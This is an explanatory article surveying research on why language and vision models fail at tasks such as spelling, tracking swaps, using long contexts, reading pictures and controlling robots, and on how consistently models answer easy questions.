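By November 2025 the leading models gave the right answer for "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on small variations. Gemini got it wrong when the word was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting remark in parentheses. There were also signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence of general spelling ability. These are a few hand-picked examples, so they show that errors still occurred but not how often.

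*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to count the characters in a string. Without reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words that took up a single token to 46.2% on those that took up six or more. With reasoning, it fell only from 100% to 75%.

Words with more tokens are also longer, which could explain some of the decline. But Larni and colleagues also used random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers split random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English, so less of the spelling is hidden. Across all tasks and settings, the random strings were clearly easier in 23 of 197 comparisons and clearly harder in 2. Tokens therefore cause errors, though they made no clear difference in most comparisons.

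Counting is difficult for models even apart from tokenization. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. Larger models do better. In the string-length task, with four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%. But when Larni and colleagues asked models for the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

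Some models read single characters instead of tokens, and they are more robust on such tasks. But at 3.2 characters per token, English text would become 3.2 times as long, and ordinary attention would need about ten times as much computation. Developers have mostly kept tokens and relied on reasoning and code to handle spelling. No theorem rules out better results with tokens, because a token's spelling never changes and a model can memorise it.

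### A fixed number of layers

In a model with 60 layers, a calculation can pass through at most 60 layers in sequence before the model produces the next token, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A longer text adds parallel work but no layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, derived a limit from this. They considered transformers in which the number of bits used for each value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and proved that in a single pass such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length. Each gate switches on if the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold. Such a circuit can do a great many operations at once, but only in a fixed number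 of rounds. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

Tracking a series of swaps is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Five balls, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5:

| Step | Balls in positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
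| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Ball A ends in position 5. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, it would have ended in position 3. The order matters, so the obvious method is to make one swap at a time. A light switch is easier to track, because its final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. A shallow circuit can count all the flips at once, so this problem is in TC⁰.

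With five or more balls, the swap problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, a larger class whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied can track five balls through an unlimited number of swaps in one pass.

The theorem does not give the number of swaps at which a particular model must fail, and that number could be very large. A model could merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merge those in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds of merging and a million 20, which might fit into a few dozen layers. But *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that proofs of this kind show only that a solution exists, not that training will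 find it.

Real models fail much sooner. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had open-weight models track four letters in four boxes. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 4.2% of the time. Each model answered either immediately or after writing out the arrangement that followed each swap. The results for the post-trained Qwen3 models, with their built-in reasoning mode off, were:

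| Parameters | 2 swaps, immediate answer | 4 to 24 swaps, immediate answer | 24 swaps, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.3% | 5.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 billion | 46.3% | 4.8% | 85.0% |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 5.1% | 69.3% |
| 14 billion | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.7% |

The theorem cannot explain the middle column, because twenty-four swaps are few and the mathematical reason the problem is hard with five objects does not apply with four, where the problem is in TC⁰. In principle, these models could have solved the task in one pass with the right parameters, but training had not produced them. Much larger models may manage more swaps without writing anything down.

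Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a reason why tracking is hard to learn. Each new state depends on the previous one, so the model has to compute it in a higher layer. Information in the higher layers cannot reach the lower layers when the model processes later tokens. In one of their examples, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Experiments on a smaller model suggest how this happens. The model interpreted "the bank" as a river bank only in its higher layers, so the lower layers could not use that interpretation when they processed the next question. Newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

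### What writing out the steps changes

Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so writing a thousand steps gives it a thousand passes through its layers. Once it has written "C D E B A", it can read the arrangement like any other text and only has to work out the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this helps a slightly idealised transformer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track anything that has a fixed number of possible states, including the five balls. If it can grow as any power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a power of the length. With no limit on the steps, a transformer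 can imitate any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

The number of steps may be impractical. One general method for checking whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that is on the order of 100 million steps.

The 2022 theorem does not limit what a reasoning model or an agent can do, because Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly excluded models that read their own output. The task is even easier for a model that can run code, because it can write a short program to make the swaps.

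Written steps help only if the model uses them. To test whether a model does, Xin replaced one arrangement in its written steps with a wrong one and let it continue. The two versions of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters carried the error through to the answer in 97% and nearly 100% of cases, so their answers did depend on the written steps. But no model returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time, so even rare mistakes matter in a long calculation.

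Agents have similar trouble keeping track of changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models on files whose locks had been switched on and off. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on a lock's original state. It moved the file that was now locked in 17 pairs of test cases and the one that was now unlocked in 4. After reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. But reasoning did not help a second small model on files whose locks had changed an odd number of times. A lock is mathematically the same as a light switch, so these failures too are habits rather than proved limits.

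Sometimes a model fails to use what it has already written. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It chose 42 in its reasoning but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

### Linear attention and state-space layers

Many recent models replace most of their attention layers with layers that keep a table of numbers and update it with every token. How well these layers can track swaps depends on the kind of update they use.

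*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that two state-space designs, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC⁰. Mamba's update makes each stored number larger or smaller and adds something new, but it never swaps one stored number with another. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the effect of many updates at once. In experiments with rearrangements of five objects, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A simple recurrent network, an older design that fully recalculates its state at every token, handled any length with one layer. But it has to process tokens one after another, which makes training on huge amounts of text slow.

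The delta rule, which Qwen and Kimi models use, comes closer. Take a table with only two entries, 5 and 2, and a key k = (1, −1)/√2. If the model keeps all the old contents (α = 1) and writes a new value of zero, the update is

S_new = S − β(Sk)kᵀ

With β = 1, the entries (5, 2) become (3.5, 3.5), which loses the information about which was which. With β = 2, they swap to become (2, 5). The usual versions of the rule keep β between 0 and 1, so they can blend entries but not swap them. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that allows β up to 2. They note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

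In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn to use the wider range. They turned the swaps into short Python programs that rearrange five variables and occasionally print some of them. A DeltaNet model that allowed β up to 2 learned the task and still succeeded on programs longer than those it was trained on. A transformer of the same size and a DeltaNet with the usual range both failed. In the successful model, one head had learned to set β to about 2 almost every time. Restricting that head alone made the model lose track of the variables.

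Real programs are harder, because a model's input often doesn't show which branch the program took. The model then has to keep a probability for every possible state, and Siems and colleagues found that the natural way of storing these probabilities can make them shrink towards zero. They also describe the gains from better state tracking on practical tasks as modest so far.

Mixing the two kinds of layer may still reduce the number of steps a model has to write out. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, a hybrid needs fewer written steps than a standard transformer. The proof does not depend on the unproven belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

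### Using a long text

Developers advertise models that accept a million tokens or more, but that is only the amount of text a model can take in. In ordinary attention, the weights that a token gives to all the others must add up to 1. Suppose one earlier token holds the answer and its score is 10 points above every other token's. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, its weight in a text of *n* tokens is

weight = 22,000 / (22,000 + n − 1)

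This comes to 96% for a text of 1,000 tokens, 18% for 100,000 and 2% for a million. A model can compensate by learning to give relevant tokens much higher scores, so the formula doesn't imply that the model must fail. But the required gap in scores grows with the length of the text, and a longer text is more likely to contain passages that look relevant but aren't.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Huang and colleagues computed each model's average score over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and again over lengths up to a million, giving the longest texts the most weight. The second average was 24.3% lower for a typical model. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 8.5%, and largest for GLM-4.7 without reasoning, at 60.5%. Part of the decline occurred because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was longer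 than a model accepts, so the model did not receive some of the evidence.

The decline also varied by task. GPT-5.2's average fell from 88.2 to 47.3 for finding particular passages and from 74.9 to 30.5 for question answering. But it scored 98.0 at learning a task from examples in the prompt, even with the longest texts included. Developers have since replaced most of the models in this test, so the ranking is out of date.

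Models have trouble with shorter texts too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mention, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3.4% to 12.4%. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. DeepSeek had found V4's retrieval steady up to 128,000 tokens, so the length a model can handle depends on the test.

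Changes to the architecture and training can reduce the losses. On RULER, a set of artificial tests, Olmo 3 7B fell from 95.8% at 4,000 tokens to 70.9% at 64,000. Merrill, Li and colleagues tested Olmo Hybrid, in which three-quarters of the layers use the delta rule. It scored 76.9% at 64,000 tokens when they adapted it to long texts in the same way as Olmo 3 7B, and 85.0% when they removed the added information about each token's position late in training. Removing that information accounted for more of the gain than the new layers did. Agents can also avoid the problem by searching a large collection and reading only the relevant parts, though they then depend on the search to find those parts.

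### Learning after training

A language model's parameters stay the same while people use it, so it doesn't learn how a company does things the way an employee does over a year. Everything it learns on the job has to fit into its context, the text it is currently processing, or into notes it can read later. The table in a delta-rule layer does change with every token, but it starts empty for each new text. An agent that adds 400,000 tokens per job would fill a million-token context in two and a half jobs, so it needs notes to benefit from earlier work.

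Developers could train a model further, so this limit comes from how they run it. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. The small network that forgot common digits while it was being trained on rare ones is an example. Companies would also have to retest a model whenever its parameters changed, and store separate parameters for each customer whose information must stay private.

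Notes can work well. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stored lessons from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. With Mistral Large as the model, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a system that could only look things up in a fixed collection. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. But most of those tasks remained unsolved, and the method needs someone to tell the agent whether it was right.

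An agent must also pick out the notes that apply to its current task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents that repair programs and save what they learn as written skills. If all tasks share one memory, a rule about boundary conditions, such as the first and last items in a list, may end up in the prompt for a sorting problem. The remedy is to limit each skill to the kinds of task that should use it. Other researchers train models to manage their own notes. Memory-R1, one of several such projects cited in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), does this with reinforcement learning.

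Researchers disagree about whether notes and long contexts are enough. GPT-5.2 could still learn from examples in very long prompts, which supports the view that they are. But it often failed to find a particular passage in texts of that length, and an agent with years of notes would need to do this. Notes are also better suited to facts and rules than to skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which experiment is promising.

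In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni argued for changing the model itself in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. They write that deployed models "remain largely static" and cannot acquire long-term capabilities. They propose alternating use with a "sleep" phase, in which the model absorbs new facts and improves its reasoning while limiting what it forgets. *Learning on the Job* tested notes against a fixed collection, not against further training, so its results don't show whether notes or further training would gain more from the same feedback.

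## Why do seeing and physical action lag behind?

Language models receive pictures as tokens too, and a picture token can hide small shapes much as a word token hides letters. Models also miscount eggs, which are not small, so there must be another cause as well. Robots depend on the same kind of vision, and they also need data about movement, which is much scarcer than text.

### How a picture becomes tokens

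In the usual design, the system first cuts an image into small squares called patches. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, has 64 patches along each side and 4,096 in total. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

A vision encoder, usually a transformer itself, turns each list into a vector and uses attention to combine information from different patches. Many designs then merge every block of two by two patches into one, which leaves 1,024 vectors. A small network called the projection converts each vector to the length the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes these 1,024 picture tokens together with the words of the question. The makers of closed models do not publish their encoders, so the details of those models may differ.

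Each token now covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the picture shows a clock with a minute hand 80 pixels long, the tip of the hand moves about 8 pixels in one minute, a quarter of the width of a token's square. The token's vector is large enough to record this movement, since the square contains 3,072 raw numbers and a token vector in a model like Kimi K3 has 7,168. But the encoder's training determines which details it keeps. Encoders learn largely from pictures with captions, and few captions give the position of a clock hand to the minute.

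Shrinking a picture before encoding it loses detail for good. If a system reduces a phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels to a width of 1,024, about one pixel in 16 remains. Letters that were 12 pixels high shrink to 3 pixels, too small for any encoder to read reliably. Larger inputs avoid this problem, but doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tokens the model must process.

### Tests that need more than one look

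*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep returning to a picture as they reason. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 kinds of task with five pictures each, or 85 items. Some tasks involve counting scattered things, and others involve following a path or comparing fine details. In one, the solver must trace a rope through all its crossings and name the labels along the way. A program drew the underlying shapes at random, so the right answer is known exactly, and an image generator turned them into realistic scenes. A short description of one of these pictures would not contain the answer.

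On a test of 85 items based on pictures, three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 items (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 still got 2 right by guessing. The models undercounted more as the true number rose. When listing what lay along a route, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never produced a complete list. When comparing two panels, they tended to say nothing differed.

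These models are no longer the newest. *HumanSightBench* includes GPT-6 Astra, and its results by ability suggest that some of these skills have since improved a lot. The table shows the share of questions that three of its eight models solved in at least one of three tries:

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
| Reading the content of text | 16.8% | 45.3% | 42.3% |
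| Judging direction from another viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Perceiving colour | 37.2% | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% | 54.1% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% | 84.2% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% | 63.9% |

The jump in line tracing is striking, but the percentages suggest that it is based on only 25 questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had mastered, which may explain part of the difference between the two OpenAI models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was used in that screening, the remaining questions would be unusually hard for it. Counting was by far the weakest ability, averaging 16.0% across the eight models.

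Clock reading has also improved, though it started from a lower level. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 study in which the best of seven models read 22.6% of clocks correctly. On ClockBench, a larger test with 180 clock designs, GPT-5.4 scored 50.6% in March 2026, still far below the human score. That is the latest score in the AI Index, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

### Why the models misread pictures

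Coarse encoding can't explain most of the models' mistakes in reading clocks, because it should mostly cause small errors, such as being a few minutes off. When people misread a clock, their median error is three minutes, but the models' median errors were between one and three hours. Mixing up the hands produces errors of that size, since 3:00 is then read as 12:15. Coarse encoding probably contributes where details are tiny.

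A second explanation is that models describe what pictures usually show rather than what is in the picture they are given. In one *HumanSightBench* question, a speech bubble in the shape of an explosion contains the letters "cirto". Four leading models, given three tries each, all answered "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout. In another question, a fox's head is turned to the front but its eyes point left, and the same four models answered that it was looking at the viewer. Su and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and do not know how common such errors are.

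Expectations do less to explain the models' errors on a picture in which 106 rings had exactly the same colour as a marked one. Asked to count the matching rings, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three tries, and the totals from all four models ranged from 16 to 171. Some of the written reasoning listed coordinates for the rings, as a careful count might, but the totals were still wrong.

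A person counting rings would look back at the picture many times. A typical model encodes the picture once, and its later reasoning can use only what the encoder kept. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model could still look actively, because its attention can move from one picture token to another as it reasons. In their tests, reasoning helped little. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at the highest setting, which cost almost a hundred times as much per picture.

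The remaining explanation is training. A caption used in training might mention a bowl of eggs without saying there are eleven. Developers could use a program to generate any number of counting problems with exact answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, but they don't say how much of this they do. The rapid gains in line tracing suggest that better training can fix at least some of these weaknesses, though OpenAI may also have changed how its models encode pictures.

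Narrow training is not enough, however. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, but not photographs, distorted dials or clocks with thinner hands. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty lies less in the data than in combining several visual cues. That would explain the results, but so would training pictures that were too much alike.

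### What tools and training have improved

Tools let a model take a second look at an image. If an agent crops a region of 256 by 256 pixels and enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024, the design described above represents that region with 1,024 tokens instead of 64. The agent can also write a program that measures or counts things directly.

On ActiveVision, such tools raised Claude Fable 5's score from 3.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6%. The agents did best at comparing details, where a program can cut out two shapes and measure them. Following a path remained hard, and none of the three agents tested counted a set of tangled loops correctly. The Fable 5 agent took about 14 minutes and cost about $7.63 per picture.

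The lack of a second look isn't the whole problem, since these agents opened images about 20 times per item and still didn't come close to human scores. The quality of each look matters too, because the agents often looked at their own program's mistake and accepted it. In a hedge maze, one program had treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drawn a route straight through it. The agent inspected the drawing and wrote that the route never crossed a hedge.

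The evidence on higher resolution is weaker. Su and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the original pictures and Qwen-3.8-Max resized ones, yet Qwen scored 62.7% on the questions about text and GPT-6 Astra 58.0%. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that resolution is unimportant, but resolution clearly isn't decisive. Training on text and pictures together from the start isn't decisive either. Google says it has trained Gemini this way since 2023, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 5 of the 85 ActiveVision items.

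On a robot, a model can also look again by moving the camera. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study covering 12 benchmarks and 8 real robot set-ups, found that GPT-6 Astra moved the camera to get the view it needed for its next action.

### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of movement data

Moravec explained his paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

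The paradox is usually described in terms of computation, as in Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*. But a shortage of data may limit current robots more. Stanford HAI notes that every piece of robot training data requires either a physical robot or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. Online videos show people folding shirts, but they don't record the forces involved or the motor commands a robot would need.

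Developers therefore often collect demonstrations by remote control. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that someone steers a robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns to imitate the recordings. The Chinese company AgiBot has about 100 humanoids that people control remotely for up to 17 hours a day, or at most 620,000 hours a year. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person about 740 million hours to read. AgiBot's robots would need about 1,200 years to record that many hours, although an hour of reading is hardly equivalent to an hour of physical work.

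Most of these recordings are used to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such models can reuse some of what they learn. Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its models can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

Another way to control a robot is to have a general-purpose language model act as a coding agent and write programs that operate it. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. This requires less data because the language model provides general knowledge and the controller handles the movement.

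The approach has recently overtaken specialised models on some tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now rank first and second in the company's index of robot benchmarks. Models that are good at coding are usually good at controlling robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra's robotics rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. On Playground's scale, that makes its odds of beating a rival on the same benchmark about nine times higher. Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. Its public data can't confirm this, but one would expect this pattern if a lack of training had been holding the models back.

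### From 12% to 96%

Published success rates for robots vary widely. In its summary, Stanford HAI says that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". The tasks are real in that they come from surveys of what people want robots to do, but the robots are simulated. The figure matches the 12.4% that the winning team achieved in the 2025 challenge for BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long activities in virtual homes. The same team completed about 26% of the individual goals, so it often did part of a job without finishing it.

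The highest figure, a 96% success rate, comes from trials at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech) in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One Google model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, moved the arms and hands. Parada (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November in a publication of the same name. Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took.

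*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, falls between these two. It put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid for ten tasks, such as playing a toy piano and watering plants. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

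The results behind that average show a familiar unevenness across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano, the abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, and every model walked to its goal each time. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

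The three results are compatible because they measure different things. At Mercedes-Benz, the robot repeated one short job with known parts in a fixed place. A household activity has many steps, and the robot has to get all of them right. If a robot succeeds at each step 96% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step activity 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). The same robot could therefore score high on a short job and low on a long activity. The winning BEHAVIOR-1K entry is also a year old, though long household activities were still among GPT-6 Astra's weakest results this October.

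A fixed setting makes physical tasks easier for robots, even those with less advanced models. Figure AI's humanoid loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Physical action can work outside a factory too, as with Waymo's self-driving cars, which were making about 450,000 trips a week by late 2025. But a car has few controls compared with a pair of hands, and it mostly has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

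Touch seems to be an important part of the difficulty. 智东西 (Zhidx) reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 93% of the time at closing the lid of a toolbox and 52% of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0% on both tasks for the earlier model. Soft objects are harder still, because they change shape when a robot picks them up.

Even in robotics, progress is fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

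### Why real robots are harder than simulated ones

In a simulation, a model can make up for poor control by trying again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, roughly tripled to 81.9% when it was allowed ten times the usual number of steps. The model had also studied recorded demonstrations beforehand. On a separate benchmark, studying demonstrations raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%, but it helped less when the new task differed from the recorded ones.

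Neither advantage carries over easily to real robots. Demonstrations are expensive to collect, and safety and mechanical wear limit how often a robot can retry. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, cannot be undone. The model also had trouble judging whether an action had worked, much as the ActiveVision agents failed to notice errors in their own drawings.

Time is another constraint. A language model that pauses to think may act on an outdated view of its surroundings. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, attributes the delays to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds, and predicts that developers will overcome them. Combining a slow language model with a fast controller already helps. For example, GPT-6 Astra could direct a humanoid while a separate program adjusted the robot's legs many times a second.

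On the real-robot version of RoboDojo, the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. According to Playground, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, most of it spent on failed attempts. If progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the best model would complete nine in ten, at about $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about one in four.

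The slower projection is based on more data than the faster one, which uses three months of data, and most of the rise in those months came from two models released within eight days of each other. But cautious predictions have also been wrong in this field. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but they learned to do both with cameras and more demonstrations.

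## Why do systems sometimes fail at tasks they can do?

A 50% success rate can mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task about half the time. In practice it is usually a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down its results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and got mixed results on the remainder, which it could do but not reliably.

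A model's attempts at the same task differ partly because it usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. One different token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning. Always taking the most probable token would make the answers more repeatable, but they could still be wrong.

### Counting repeated attempts

Pass@k counts a success in any of *k* attempts, so it measures what a model can do if something picks out the success. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed, and it measures reliability. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts were correct, the estimates are

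pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*.

Suppose a model gets 5 of 6 attempts right. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. Every choice includes at least one correct attempt, so pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 choices leave out the failed attempt, so pass^4, the chance that all four are correct, is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but six attempts are too few to know the true success rate, and on average this shortcut overestimates reliability.

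### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Oran Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, applies these measures to questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new "seed" questions for each ability. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five leading models also had to get the seed wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each seed, such as by renaming things or changing the layout of a picture, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it.

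This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people answered each seed question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed, and another 115 because of ambiguous or faulty questions. They then removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions, 58% of them with pictures.

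Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that 16 attempts all succeed, four at each of the four questions in a family.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
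| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts in a family had to succeed. The stricter score also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on whole families. A few of those points come from refusals, since Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time.

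The 100% figures make the models look more capable than they are, because a model needs to solve only one of the four questions in a family to get credit. On individual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@4 of 97.9% and a pass^4 of 97.5%, so it was almost perfectly consistent. Most of its errors came from about 11 questions that it almost never got right. Flash-Lite was much less consistent, at 83.6% and 52.6%. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from questions it solved only sometimes.

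A model may always fail a question that is nearly identical to ones it always answers correctly. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families of similar questions with any failure had only one troublesome question. Different models tended to fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 attempts at that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 attempts at the other three questions. Reviewers had found nothing wrong with the variant, so some detail that people hardly notice must make it hard for models.

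Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, found a similar pattern in networks small enough to check thoroughly. Each network had to add up some numbers, put the total into one of three categories, and combine that category with what had happened earlier to predict the next one. The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on specially constructed sequences they put up to 25 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcomes. They tended to misjudge the category when a total was close to a cutoff. The networks had learned an approximation of the rule that works for typical inputs. Nobody has shown that large language models fail for the same reason, but if they do, that would explain why a small change to a question can matter so much.

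### Where more reasoning helps

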